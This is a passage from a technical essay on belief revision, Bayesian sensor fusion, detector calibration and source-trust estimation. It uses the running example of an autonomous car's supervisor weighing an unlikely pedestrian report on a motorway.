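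The result of a revision also depends on how the supervisor stores its beliefs. A belief set is infinite, so a real program keeps a finite list of rules and facts, called a *belief base*, and derives other statements as it needs them. Suppose two supervisors both believe "motorway speed is safe here", but one derived it from the belief that the road is clear and the other stored it as a separate fact. When they accept the report of a pedestrian ahead, the first loses the statement because it no longer believes the road is clear. The second can keep it, since it doesn't formally contradict "there is a pedestrian ahead" unless some other rule connects them. A designer should therefore store conclusions with their reasons or leave them out of the base.

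AGM revision can also be slow. Almeida and Casals note that it is co-NP-complete in general, which means no known method is fast in every case. Four worlds are easy to rank, but each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of worlds. A supervisor with 30 such questions would have about a billion worlds to rank, so a practical system has to use a compact representation or an approximation.

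### When another report arrives

AGM revision takes a belief set and a statement and returns a new belief set but no new ordering, so it doesn't determine how the supervisor should handle its next conflict. Friedman and Halpern point out that many orderings fit the same belief set, as the three rankings of the motorway worlds do. If the next report is consistent with the supervisor's current beliefs, the supervisor just adds it, by the vacuity postulate. But a detector's reports often contradict each other from one moment to the next, and then the postulates barely constrain the result.

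Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, proposed four more postulates for sequences of reports. Their idea is that accepting p is evidence about p, so it should shift the worlds where p is true relative to those where p is false, without changing the order within either group.

| If | then |
|---|---|
| q entails p | accepting p and then q gives the same beliefs as accepting q alone |
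| q contradicts p | accepting p and then q gives the same beliefs as accepting q alone |
| accepting q alone would lead to belief in p | accepting p and then q does too |
| accepting q alone would not lead to belief in ¬p | accepting p and then q does not either |

In symbols, the conclusion of the top two rows is (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. For example, once the supervisor has accepted "there is a pedestrian in the left lane", its beliefs are the same whether or not it had earlier accepted "there is a pedestrian ahead". Under the other two rows, accepting p never counts against p later.

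These postulates work only if K stands for the beliefs together with their ordering. Friedman and Halpern report that other logicians showed the postulate for contradicting reports to be inconsistent with AGM if revision depends on the belief set alone. The supervisor therefore has to store the ordering and revise it too.

Darwiche and Pearl gave a method that does this. To accept a statement it doesn't already believe, the supervisor shifts all the worlds where the statement is true by the same amount, so that the lowest has rank 0. It then shifts all the worlds where the statement is false by the same amount as each other, so that the lowest has rank 1. Suppose the supervisor starts with no opinion about an object ahead. It accepts that the object is a person, then that it is moving, and then, after a closer look, that it is not a person.

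| Possible world | Start | After "person" | After "moving" | After "not a person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, moving | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person, still | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Not a person, moving | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Not a person, still | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At the end, the only world of rank 0 contains a moving object that is not a person. The supervisor has revised its belief about what the object is but still believes that it is moving, which is surely right.

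A method by Craig Boutilier does less well. It moves only the least surprising worlds where the new statement is true and keeps the order of the others. After the same three reports, the two worlds without a person are tied, and the supervisor no longer believes that the object is moving. Darwiche and Pearl made this objection with an animal that looks like a bird, then looks red, and then turns out to be a mammal. Learning that it is a mammal would not make anyone stop believing that it was red. The software in the Uber test car had a similar flaw because it discarded an object's past positions whenever the object's label changed.

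Boutilier's method satisfies all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Jin and Thielscher show in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* that these postulates, even combined with the AGM postulates, still allow a system to discard everything it has recently learned as soon as one new fact contradicts its beliefs. They add an independence postulate to prevent this.

The postulate for contradicting reports can make the supervisor lose information that the later report doesn't contradict. Suppose the supervisor accepts a single message, "there is a pedestrian ahead and a van on the hard shoulder", and then accepts "there is no pedestrian ahead". The later statement contradicts the message as a whole, so the postulate requires the supervisor to end up with the beliefs it would have had without the message, and it loses its belief about the van. If the perceiver sends the pedestrian and the van as separate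 statements, a method such as Darwiche and Pearl's can drop the pedestrian and keep the van.

### Why the latest report always wins

Under AGM, entrenchment can't protect the supervisor from false reports. When the supervisor revises by the statement that a pedestrian is ahead, the success postulate requires it to believe that statement, however firmly it believed that nobody was ahead. Entrenchment affects only which other beliefs it gives up.

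If the supervisor revised its beliefs to match every report, it would believe the false ones too, and each false report would also lower its confidence in a map or rule that was correct in that case.

The new belief is not protected from later reports either. Almeida and Casals observe that in AGM, new information overrides even entrenched beliefs but loses that priority once it is in the belief set. Darwiche and Pearl's method has the same weakness, because it gives a newly accepted statement the smallest possible firmness and does not increase it when the same report arrives again. After ten reports of a pedestrian and then one of an empty road, the supervisor would believe that the road is empty. Friedman and Halpern ask why a new belief should be so weak, and find no well-motivated answer to how firm it should be.

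Making the new belief as firm as possible would be worse. In what Almeida and Casals call radical revision, the worlds where the new statement is false become inaccessible. If the supervisor accepted a report of a pedestrian who wasn't there, no later sensor reading could remove that belief.

The usual defence of the success postulate is that revision starts only after the supervisor has accepted a statement. Gärdenfors took a belief set to consist of accepted statements, so on this reading the supervisor naturally believes a statement after accepting it. Friedman and Halpern consider this reasonable but warn that deciding what to accept is not trivial. They imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a lighter novel from the tower of Pisa, and they land together. She probably won't give up her theory after one trial, though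 she might after several.

A designer can also keep the success postulate by changing the statement that the supervisor accepts. The supervisor can revise its beliefs by "the detector has reported a pedestrian", then work out whether a pedestrian is there from how plausible that report would be in each possible world. A later model by Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern works this way.

Both defences are logically sound, but they leave the decision about whether to believe the detector outside AGM. On the motorway, a person's life may depend on that decision.

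### Revision with a filter

Other logicians have dropped the success postulate and made the decision whether to accept the report part of the revision. The simplest version is *credibility-limited revision*, which Hansson, Fermé and colleagues presented in a 2001 paper of the same name. The designer specifies a set C of credible statements. If p is in C, the supervisor revises by p in the ordinary way. Otherwise, it keeps its old beliefs.

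One way to choose C is to protect certain core beliefs and treat a statement as credible only if it is consistent with them. David Makinson proposed this under the name *screened revision*. On the motorway, the result depends entirely on what the designer puts in the core:

- If the core contains only the rule, the supervisor accepts the pedestrian and always concludes that it has left the motorway.
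- If the core contains only the map, the supervisor accepts the pedestrian and always concludes that the rule has an exception.
- If the core contains both, the supervisor rejects every report of a pedestrian, which is the policy of always trusting the rule.

Credibility-limited revision can reject a false report only when the report conflicts with what the supervisor already believes. One of its postulates requires the supervisor to add any statement that doesn't conflict with its current beliefs (Sauerwald, 2024, *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces*). On a town street, where the supervisor has no belief about whether anyone is ahead, it would accept a false report of a pedestrian.

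The set C also can't be defined by a simple probability threshold. Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle (2021), in *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope*, set out two conditions for acceptable statements. If a statement is acceptable, so is everything that follows from it. And if "p or q" is acceptable, at least one of p and q must be acceptable by itself.

The detector scored the person pushing a bicycle 0.40 for "pedestrian" and 0.35 for "cyclist". If C contains every statement with a probability above 0.5, it contains "pedestrian or cyclist", at 0.75, but neither "pedestrian" nor "cyclist" alone. This breaks the condition on "or", yet accepting the vaguer statement and leaving the details open seems the right response to such an image.

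*Selective revision* lets the supervisor accept only part of a report by replacing the report with a weaker statement that follows from it. For example, from "there is a pedestrian ahead" the supervisor might accept only "there is something ahead". The designer must still decide how much to weaken each report.

#### Doubt without belief

A supervisor may also have good reason to doubt that the road is clear without having enough evidence to believe in a pedestrian. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, study a method with an outcome for this case. It has a set of highly credible statements, C_H, and a set of less credible ones, C_L:

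- If p is in C_H, the new belief set is K ∗ p.
- If p is in C_L, the new belief set is (K ∗ p) ∩ K, which contains only the old beliefs that would survive if the supervisor accepted p.
- If p is in neither, the belief set remains K.

The middle case is the same as contracting by ¬p. The supervisor stops believing that p is false but doesn't start believing that it is true. Its beliefs about the motorway then depend on both the ordering and the level of credibility. The table uses the "reliable map" and "doubtful map" rankings from above.

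| Credibility of "pedestrian ahead" | Reliable map | Doubtful map |
|---|---|---|
| High | The car is on a motorway with a pedestrian ahead | The car is on another road with a pedestrian ahead |
| Low | The car is on a motorway, and there may or may not be a pedestrian | Either this is a motorway and nobody is ahead, or it is another road and a pedestrian is |
| None | The car is on a motorway and nobody is ahead | The car is on a motorway and nobody is ahead |

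The middle row is valuable because it avoids both simple mistakes. The supervisor doesn't infer nonexistent pedestrians, but it can no longer prove that the road is empty. If it had derived "motorway speed is safe here" from the empty road, it loses that conclusion too.

The bottom row can keep the supervisor from recognizing a hazard. Under the condition that Garapa and colleagues use, a supervisor that accepts any credible statement must still believe that statements credible at neither level are false. Suppose that "there is a pedestrian ahead" is in neither set, and the supervisor accepts that a car has stopped on the hard shoulder with its door open. It must go on believing that no pedestrian is ahead, although a driver is likely to be on foot in this situation. To avoid this, the supervisor has to change what it counts as credible as evidence comes in. Sauerwald and colleagues study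 how that can happen, and note that researchers have given it little explicit attention.

#### Where to set the filter

None of these methods determines whether a report of a pedestrian on a motorway belongs among the credible statements. Garapa and colleagues define their method for sets C_H and C_L that the designer has already chosen. Sauerwald and colleagues state that, for any set of statements that includes the current beliefs and meets the two conditions on acceptable statements, some credibility-limited revision accepts exactly that set. A designer can therefore accept every report of a pedestrian, or reject all of them, and still satisfy the postulates.

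These methods also assign credibility to a statement regardless of the evidence for it. With a fixed set C, the supervisor must treat "There is a pedestrian ahead" the same way whether it comes from one blurred frame or from three sensors that have tracked a walking figure for two seconds. To treat the two reports differently, it needs the error rate for each kind of report and the frequency of pedestrians on the motorway.

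## Weighing an unreliable report against the prior

Conclusive evidence of a pedestrian would override the supervisor's prior, however low it was. A detector's report has a weaker effect, which depends on how common pedestrians are and how often the detector reports one when one is present and when none is.

### One report, then a second

Bayes' rule combines these quantities. In terms of odds, it is a single multiplication:

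odds after the report = odds before × P(report | pedestrian) ÷ P(report | no pedestrian)

The odds before the report are the *prior odds*, and the fraction that multiplies them is the *likelihood ratio*. The detector reports 95% of pedestrians and gives a false report in 1 of 1,000 empty situations, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.001 = 950. The prior odds of a pedestrian are 1 to 99,999. One report raises them to 950 to 99,999, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

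Counting cases gives the same answer. Among ten million situations, 100 include a pedestrian, and the detector reports 95 of them. The situations without a pedestrian produce about 10,000 false reports, so only 95 of about 10,095 reports are true.

The supervisor should therefore still conclude that the road is clear. But the report has made a pedestrian over 900 times as likely as before, and discarding it would lose that information. Whether a 0.9% chance of a pedestrian justifies slowing down depends on how bad braking unnecessarily is compared with hitting someone.

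If an independent second sensor with the same error rates also reports a pedestrian, the supervisor multiplies the odds by 950 again, which brings them to 902,500 to 99,999, a probability of 90%. If the second sensor instead reports no pedestrian, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.999, or about 1 to 20, and the odds fall to roughly 1 to 2,100.

The prior should describe the situation the car is in, not motorways in general. Suppose a pedestrian is present in 1 of 100 situations where a car has stopped on the hard shoulder with its door open. The prior odds are then 1 to 99, and a single report raises the probability to about 91%.

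### What independence contributes

Multiplying one likelihood ratio by another is correct only if the measurements are *conditionally independent*. In the motorway example, this means that once we know whether a pedestrian is there, knowing one sensor's report doesn't help us predict the other's. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the general formula for combining sensors, which requires the same assumption and multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each measurement.

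If the sensors share a cause of error, the second report is worth less. Its likelihood ratio has to take the first report as given:

P(second report | first report, pedestrian) ÷ P(second report | first report, no pedestrian)

If the second sensor repeats every false report of the first, the bottom of this fraction is 1. The top cannot be more than 1, so the second report adds nothing. The table shows intermediate cases, assuming that the second sensor still detects 95% of pedestrians independently and has its usual error rate when the shared cause is absent.

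| Share of the detector's false reports that the second sensor is bound to repeat | Probability of a pedestrian after two reports |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| All | 0.9% |

Even a 1% overlap halves the probability, because independent double errors are so rare that a few shared ones outnumber them. Adding more sensors with the same weakness doesn't help much. If they all register a picture of a person on a lorry as a pedestrian, the odds that a pedestrian is really there can never rise above about 1 to 10, however many sensors agree, because such pictures are ten times as common as pedestrians.

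### The same reasoning with ranks

AGM revision requires the supervisor to accept every report it receives. *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations* (Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern, 1998) removes this requirement by applying Bayesian reasoning to ranks instead of probabilities.

The rank of a statement is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true. The rank of B given A is

rank(B | A) = rank(A and B) − rank(A)

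This mirrors conditional probability, with subtraction in place of division. Similarly, ranks add where probabilities multiply, and the minimum replaces the sum. A rank can be read as an order of magnitude, so rank 1 is roughly 1 in 10, rank 2 is 1 in 100, and so on.

In its general form, the model ranks whole histories, each made up of a state of the world and a sequence of observations. This lets it handle reports that follow a pattern. Boutilier and colleagues imagine a market researcher who sends someone several questionnaires about their salary and expects exaggerated answers. After answers of $60,000 and then $70,000, the researcher believes that the salary is $50,000, a figure the person never gave, and that the person exaggerates more each time.

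Ranking every possible sequence of reports would be a huge task, so the model usually adds a *Markov assumption*. Under this assumption, how surprising a report is depends only on the state of the world, and not on earlier reports or the time. It is the counterpart of conditional independence. The designer then needs only a prior rank for each world and a rank for each report in each world. When a report arrives, the supervisor updates every world w:

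new rank(w) = rank(report | w) + old rank(w) − m

Here m is the smallest value of rank(report | w) + old rank(w) over all worlds w. Subtracting m gives the least surprising world rank 0.

In the running example, a pedestrian has prior rank 5 (1 in 100,000) and a false report has rank 3 (1 in 1,000). A report of a real pedestrian is unsurprising, so it has rank 0.

| Step | Pedestrian | No pedestrian |
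|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 5 | 0 |
| Add the rank of the first report | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Subtract 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the rank of the second report | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Subtract 2 | 0 | 1 |

After one report, the supervisor still believes that nobody is there, but less firmly. After two, it believes that a pedestrian is there. The ranks also agree with the exact probabilities. A pedestrian at rank 2 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 100, and the exact figure was 0.9%. An empty road at rank 1 corresponds to 1 in 10, and the exact figure was 10%.

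A rejected report therefore still makes the supervisor more likely to accept the next one. Other methods lose this effect. For example, *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) describes a method that ranks observations by reliability and, when they cannot all be true, discards the least reliable ones instead of weakening them.

Accumulating ranks also prevents one report of an empty road from cancelling ten reports of a pedestrian, as it could under Darwiche and Pearl's method. Ten independent reports of a pedestrian would put the empty road at rank 25. Finding nobody on the next look has rank 1 if a pedestrian is there, so it would lower the empty road's rank only to 24.

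The same update can determine which of its other beliefs the supervisor should give up. Suppose a map error has rank 4 and a pedestrian on an ordinary road has rank 2. A pedestrian on an ordinary road that the map shows as a motorway then has prior rank 4 + 2 = 6, while a pedestrian on the motorway has prior rank 5. After two reports, the motorway with a pedestrian has rank 0 and the ordinary road with a pedestrian has rank 1. The supervisor therefore believes that there is a pedestrian, that the map is correct and that the rule has an exception.

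Ranks are coarse, however. If ten separate causes each produce a false report in 1 of 1,000 situations, false reports occur in about 1 of 100, but the rank of a false report stays at 3 because the minimum ignores how many causes there are. The 1998 model also assumes that the world doesn't change while reports come in. Hunter and Delgrande (2006), in *Belief Change in the Context of Fallible Actions and Observations*, drop that assumption by ranking both the possible states and the possible actions at each moment. A supervisor could then compare "the sensor made a mistake" with "the person has left the road".

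#### From a probability to a belief

Probabilities have no counterpart to rank 0, so a supervisor that uses them needs some other way to decide what to believe. Believing everything above a probability threshold can lead to contradictions, even if the threshold is very high. In a lottery with a thousand tickets, the supervisor would believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one will win.

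Delgrande, in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Noisy Sensors*, avoids this by applying the threshold to a set of worlds. The supervisor collects the most probable worlds until their total probability reaches a chosen confidence level, and believes whatever is true in all of them. At a 95% confidence level, it would believe the motorway is empty after one report, because that world alone has a probability of 99%. After two independent reports, the world with the pedestrian has a probability of only 90%, so the set includes both worlds and the supervisor has no belief about whether the pedestrian is there. After a third, it would believe the pedestrian is there.

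As a side effect of this method, a report can lead the supervisor to believe something the report was not about. In one of Delgrande's examples, an agent that already believes *a* receives another report of *a*. This makes the most probable world, in which *b* is also true, just probable enough to reach the confidence level on its own. The agent now believes *b* as well, although it has received no report of *b*.

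### When repeated reports strengthen the opposite belief

Boutilier and colleagues show that whether repeated reports of a pedestrian eventually convince the supervisor depends on the detector. They define three conditions, each of which must hold for every statement P the detector can report.

| Condition | Definition |
|---|---|
| Informative | In any given world, a report of something true is less surprising than a report of something false |
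| Credible | A report of P is less surprising in every world where P is true than in any world where P is false |
| Accurate | A report of P is impossible in any world where P is false |

The informativeness condition sounds like enough to make a sensor useful, but it isn't. In their counterexample, applied here to pedestrians, the detector usually issues no report at all. Its reports have these ranks:

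| Report | Pedestrian there | Nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian" | 3 | 2 |
| "No pedestrian" | 4 | 1 |

The detector is informative, because the true report has the lower rank in each column. But a report of a pedestrian is more surprising when there is a pedestrian (rank 3) than when there isn't (rank 2). If the supervisor starts with no opinion, then after n reports of a pedestrian the total rank is 3n for the world with a pedestrian and 2n for the empty road. The supervisor therefore believes the road is empty, and each further report of a pedestrian makes it more certain.

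This conclusion is right for such a detector. A night camera might behave this way if it rarely detected people in dark clothes but more often mistook reflective signs for people. A report of P is not always evidence for P. Whether it is depends on how likely that same report is in different worlds, whereas informativeness is a comparison of different reports in the same world.

Boutilier and colleagues prove that if a sensor is credible, one report of P convinces a supervisor that doesn't already disbelieve P. If the supervisor does disbelieve P, enough repeated reports will convince it, unless its prior or its earlier observations have ruled P out completely. In the running example, each report from the detector shifts the balance by 3 ranks, so it takes two to overcome a prior rank of 5.

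If false reports are impossible, the supervisor must believe each report as soon as it arrives. AGM's success postulate, which requires that new information always be accepted, is therefore reasonable when the sensor is perfect and the supervisor knows it. Deriving the other AGM postulates requires a further assumption about how likely the agent is to test each statement.

Credibility is hard to achieve because it has to hold for every world in which P is false. For example, the picture on the lorry causes 1 in 10 of the detector's false reports, which gives it a prior rank of 4. A report is as unsurprising with the picture as with a real pedestrian, so credibility fails.

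| Possible world | Before any report | After one report | After two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Picture on a lorry | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing there | 0 | 0 | 2 or more |

Repeated reports rule out an empty road but can't distinguish a real person from a picture of one. The supervisor therefore ranks the picture as the most likely explanation and a real pedestrian second. To tell the two apart, it needs a different kind of evidence, such as a distance measurement showing that the "person" is flat and moving at the speed of a lorry.

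### Where the weights come from

All these calculations depend on how often the detector issues a report with and without a pedestrian present. A detector's confidence score isn't a likelihood ratio, so it can't replace those frequencies.

A detector's score is at best a probability for the images used to test it. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection under changed conditions, calls a detector *calibrated* when its scores match how often it is correct, so that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are right. That percentage depends both on how well the detector recognises pedestrians and on how common they were in the test images.

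Suppose a detector is calibrated on images in which one in ten candidate objects is a pedestrian, and it gives an object on the motorway a score of 0.95. The score corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, and the prior odds in the calibration images were 1 to 9, so the likelihood ratio is 19 × 9 = 171. With the motorway's prior odds of 1 to 99,999, the probability of a pedestrian is about 0.2%. This conversion assumes that pedestrians and the things that resemble them get the same spread of scores on the motorway as in the calibration images.

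Setting the probability of a pedestrian to 0.95 would ignore the prior. *Jeffrey's rule* does this when a designer gives it the raw score, because it treats its input as the new probability. Delgrande contrasts it with Bayes' rule, using a sensor that is right 80% of the time about whether a light is on. If the prior probability that the light is on is 50%, Bayes' rule raises it to 80% after one report that it is on and to 94% after two. Under Jeffrey's rule, a second message that the probability is 80% would change nothing.

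A designer can avoid the conversion by measuring the likelihood ratio directly. In *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) treat the score as a sensor measurement. For a robot looking for doors and signs, they model how likely each score is from each viewpoint, both when the object is there and when it isn't. The ratio of these two likelihoods can then be used in Bayes' rule.

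The measurements also have to count the right kind of error. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates false detections near a real pedestrian, such as a box of the wrong size, from *ghost detections*, which have nothing to do with any pedestrian. Every false report on an empty motorway is a ghost detection, so a general false-alarm rate from city streets would include errors that can't happen on the motorway.

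#### When conditions change

A weight that is correct on a clear day can be wrong at night. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. To measure calibration error, they grouped detections with similar scores and averaged the gaps between each group's average score and the share of its detections that were correct. A perfectly calibrated detector has an error of 0.

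The error of the three YOLO detectors stayed below 0.03 in every condition. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain, and that of DETR, which uses a transformer network, rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. DETR was much less accurate than the others even on clear days, so its result may reflect poor training more than a weakness of its design. The bad-weather images also came from a different collection, which may explain some of the changes.

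Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a detector finds people. YOLO11m, the best YOLO model on clear days, found 55% of the people in clear images but only 36% at night, while its calibration error fell slightly. The error measure covers only the detections a model makes, so missed people don't affect it. At night, the supervisor could trust this detector's scores about as much as on clear days, but it should treat the absence of a report as much weaker evidence that the road is empty.

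Detection thresholds have a similar problem. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) found in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that a threshold set on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects missed 28–36% of them at night. Lowering the threshold enough to bring the miss rate back to 20% produced 43–117 false alarms per image.

They also trained a second model to turn the detector's outputs into calibrated probabilities. Its probabilities were very accurate on new images from the collection it was trained on. But in fog images from another collection, objects that it gave about a 9% probability of being real were real 17% of the time. Here the probabilities were too low, which on a motorway would make the supervisor more likely to suppress a true report.

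An overconfident report can be worse than no report. *Language as a Sensor* (2026) describes experiments in which a robot combined camera observations with estimates of an object's location that various models derived from spoken or written language. With the overconfident models, the robot gave the true location less probability than a uniform distribution over the whole space would have. Only a model trained to give calibrated estimates improved on that baseline throughout.

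Errors in the weights also multiply when reports are combined. If fog raises the detector's rate of false reports from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the likelihood ratio drops from 950 to 95. After two independent reports, the probability of a pedestrian is 8%, but a supervisor using the clear-day figure would calculate 90%. The false-report rate matters far more here than the detection rate. If the detector found only 60% of pedestrians instead of 95%, but kept its clear-day false-report rate, the likelihood ratio would still be 600.

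Recalibrating for new conditions is difficult. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* explains that the usual techniques need labelled examples from those conditions. The designer can collect such examples for fog or darkness, but correct reports of a pedestrian on a motorway are so rare that even a large test may contain none.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A camera produces many images a second, but they should not be treated as independent evidence, because the same object can fool the detector in each one. If a road sign fooled it in ten successive frames, multiplying the odds by 950 for each frame would give odds of trillions of trillions to one that a pedestrian was there.

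Velez and colleagues explain why it is wrong to treat a detector's responses to successive images as independent. If a robot stands still and looks at an unchanging scene, its detector will respond in almost the same way to every image, so after a handful of images, more add no new information. The images are independent only given both the object and its surroundings, including the lighting and anything else that might affect the detector's response. Modelling all of that is impractical, so Velez and colleagues keep a history of observations and learn how strongly the scores from nearby viewpoints are related.

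More recent 3D mapping systems use simpler corrections. *EvidMTL* (2025) gives less weight to repeated measurements from similar viewpoints. *Matisse* (2026) favours new viewpoints but still treats observations as conditionally independent, and the paper acknowledges that near-identical views can make the system overconfident. A car on a motorway has some advantage because it moves about 30 metres every second, so a reflection that looks like a person from one position may not look like one from the next.

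Repeated processing of one image is an even clearer case, as when a supervisor runs three networks on the same frame or puts the same question to one model several times. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* that a supervisor can't tell from the outputs alone whether they came from one image or several, because the numbers could be identical either way. It needs a record of where each output came from.

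Their method, PACT, uses such a record to group outputs that share an origin. For each option, it keeps only the smallest amount of evidence that any member of a group gives, then adds up the evidence from different groups. In a test with robots working alongside people, the researchers made as many as eight copies of each output, and none of PACT's 720 decisions changed. The drawback is that PACT discards any stronger evidence within a group. Separate groups can also still share a cause of error that the record doesn't contain.

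Jin and colleagues also found that ordinary accuracy tests can miss double counting. In 4 of 12 tests, wrongly treating copies as separate evidence improved two standard scores for probability forecasts. A designer who tuned the system only on those scores might choose the version that counts evidence twice.

#### Different sensors

Sensors that work on different principles should share fewer errors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances. But it also identifies faults that defeat this redundancy. Software can freeze or delay the data before the system combines it, and an error in the sensors' recorded positions can shift what they detect, even though each sensor appears healthy. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) likewise concludes that different sensing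 principles reduce shared causes of error but cannot eliminate them.

Sensors can also err together just because conditions vary. Suppose each sensor gives a false report in 1 of 10 situations in fog and almost never in clear weather, and that 1% of situations are foggy. Its average error rate is 1 in 1,000, as in the running example. If the errors were independent overall, both sensors would err together in 1 of 1,000,000 situations. Instead, they do so in 1 of 10,000, all in fog.

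*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a binomial model, which treats sensor errors as independent, and a beta-binomial model, which allows for dependence, in effect by letting the error rate vary from one situation to the next. If the supervisor has information that conditions are foggy, it can do better still by using the error rates for fog.

#### Different models

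Having several AI models check the same report may not provide independent evidence. The best recent measurements come from language models and show that their errors are strongly related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, about double the baseline or more. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and, less expectedly, for more accurate models.

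Voting does little to correct errors of this kind. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the models that were wrong usually agreed with one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical between human forecasters.

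Those tests used questions in words, so their figures don't apply to pedestrian detectors. But *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also measured related errors on image and numerical data, including a strong correlation between two neural networks that predicted house prices. A designer who adds a second detector should measure how often both give a false report on the same empty road, because this can't be calculated from their separate error rates.

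### Learning how far to trust a source

A supervisor can also adjust its trust in a source as it gains experience. The standard tool is a *Beta distribution*, which here means keeping two running totals, α for evidence that the source is reliable and β for evidence that it isn't. The estimated reliability is α ÷ (α + β). Both totals start at 1, so the estimate starts at a neutral 0.5.

NeST-Bayes, which Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems*, developed for groups of robots, combines these totals with a neural network. The robots tell one another what they see and where, but some are adversaries that invent objects or hide real ones. The system doesn't know beforehand which robots to trust. At each moment it works in three steps:

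- It draws a graph of robots and reported objects. Links show that a robot reported an object, that it failed to report one within its field of view, or that two robots agree or contradict each other.
- A neural network passes information along the links and gives each robot and object a score s between 0 and 1. The network learned to do this from simulations in which the designers knew which robots were honest.
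- It adds s to α and 1 − s to β, but only if another robot was in a position to check. Otherwise the totals stay the same.

Five checks that each score 0.9 bring α to 5.5 and β to 1.5, for a trust of 0.79. After 100 time steps, the system accepts the robots with a trust of at least 0.5. It accepts an object if the accepted robots that reported it give it an average trust of at least 0.5, with higher-trust robots weighted more heavily.

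The table compares NeST-Bayes with a simpler method that uses the same links but adds up agreements and contradictions by fixed rules. Precision and recall here apply to both robots and objects. Accepting a robot is correct if it is honest, and accepting an object is correct if it is real.

| Test (precision / recall, %) | Robots, fixed rules | Robots, NeST-Bayes | Objects, fixed rules | Objects, NeST-Bayes |
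|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversaries | 93.3 / 79.2 | 98.6 / 95.8 | 94.7 / 95.1 | 98.0 / 93.7 |
| 40–50% of robots are adversaries | 73.8 / 49.3 | 89.1 / 85.9 | 86.2 / 82.2 | 93.3 / 86.5 |
| Cautious adversaries | 88.8 / 86.9 | 86.5 / 92.5 | 95.5 / 94.5 | 97.0 / 94.4 |
| Simulated warehouse, 2 of 5 robots are adversaries | 87.7 / 61.3 | 92.5 / 92.0 | 87.7 / 81.6 | 97.3 / 85.0 |

Most of the improvement is in recognising honest robots, which the fixed rules often reject because liars have contradicted them. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of the network that passes information between robots and objects, recall for robots fell from 95.5% to 75.4%.

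Against the cautious adversaries, NeST-Bayes does only slightly better than trusting every robot, with a precision of 86.5% compared with 85.1%. These adversaries mainly invent objects that other robots already seem to support and hide those that nobody else has reported, so they cause few contradictions. Honest sensors with a shared flaw would be just as hard to catch. If the picture on the lorry fooled every car nearby, the cars would confirm one another's reports and gain trust.

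The method would have other limits on a motorway. Each robot has a single trust score, so a car could earn a high score by correctly reporting thousands of vehicles, which would show little about how well it detects people at night. Old checks also count as much as new ones. If a camera scored 0.9 on 100 checks and then became so dirty that it scored 0.1, its trust would drop below 0.5 only after more than 100 further checks.

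The design judges sources by comparing them with other observers, not with a rule about what should be there, and this part of it is well suited to true anomalies. If a supervisor scored its detector against the rule that there are no pedestrians on motorways, it would count every report of a real pedestrian there as an error and trust the detector less after each correct report.

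## Writing rules that allow for exceptions

The supervisor's rule that there are no pedestrians on motorways is slightly false, so every real pedestrian on a motorway contradicts it. A designer can instead write the rule to allow for exceptions, so that a driver who gets out of a broken-down car doesn't contradict it.

### What goes wrong with strict rules

Classical logic is *monotonic*, so adding a premise never removes a conclusion. From "this is a motorway" and "there are no pedestrians on motorways", the supervisor concludes that nobody is on the road ahead. If we then add the premise that a driver has climbed out of an overturned lorry there, the supervisor concludes that somebody is on the road, but it also still concludes that nobody is.

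The designer could write the exceptions into the rule: "there are no pedestrians on motorways unless there is a breakdown, a crash or road works". But the list will never be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* makes this point about laws of nature, which have exceptions that nobody has met yet and that perhaps nobody can imagine. A longer list also makes the rule harder to use, because the supervisor has to establish that none of the exceptions applies. If it can't see round the next bend, it can't rule out a breakdown there, so it can't use the rule to conclude that there are no pedestrians.

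In a *nonmonotonic* logic, a new premise can remove a conclusion. Such logics use *default rules*, which hold unless there is reason to think the case is an exception. The supervisor can assume there is no breakdown round the bend until it has evidence of one. If it gets that evidence, it withdraws the conclusion but keeps the rule.

### Two defaults, two sets of conclusions

Reiter, who developed the theory of diagnosis described earlier, also introduced *default logic*, in 1980. Its rules have three parts:

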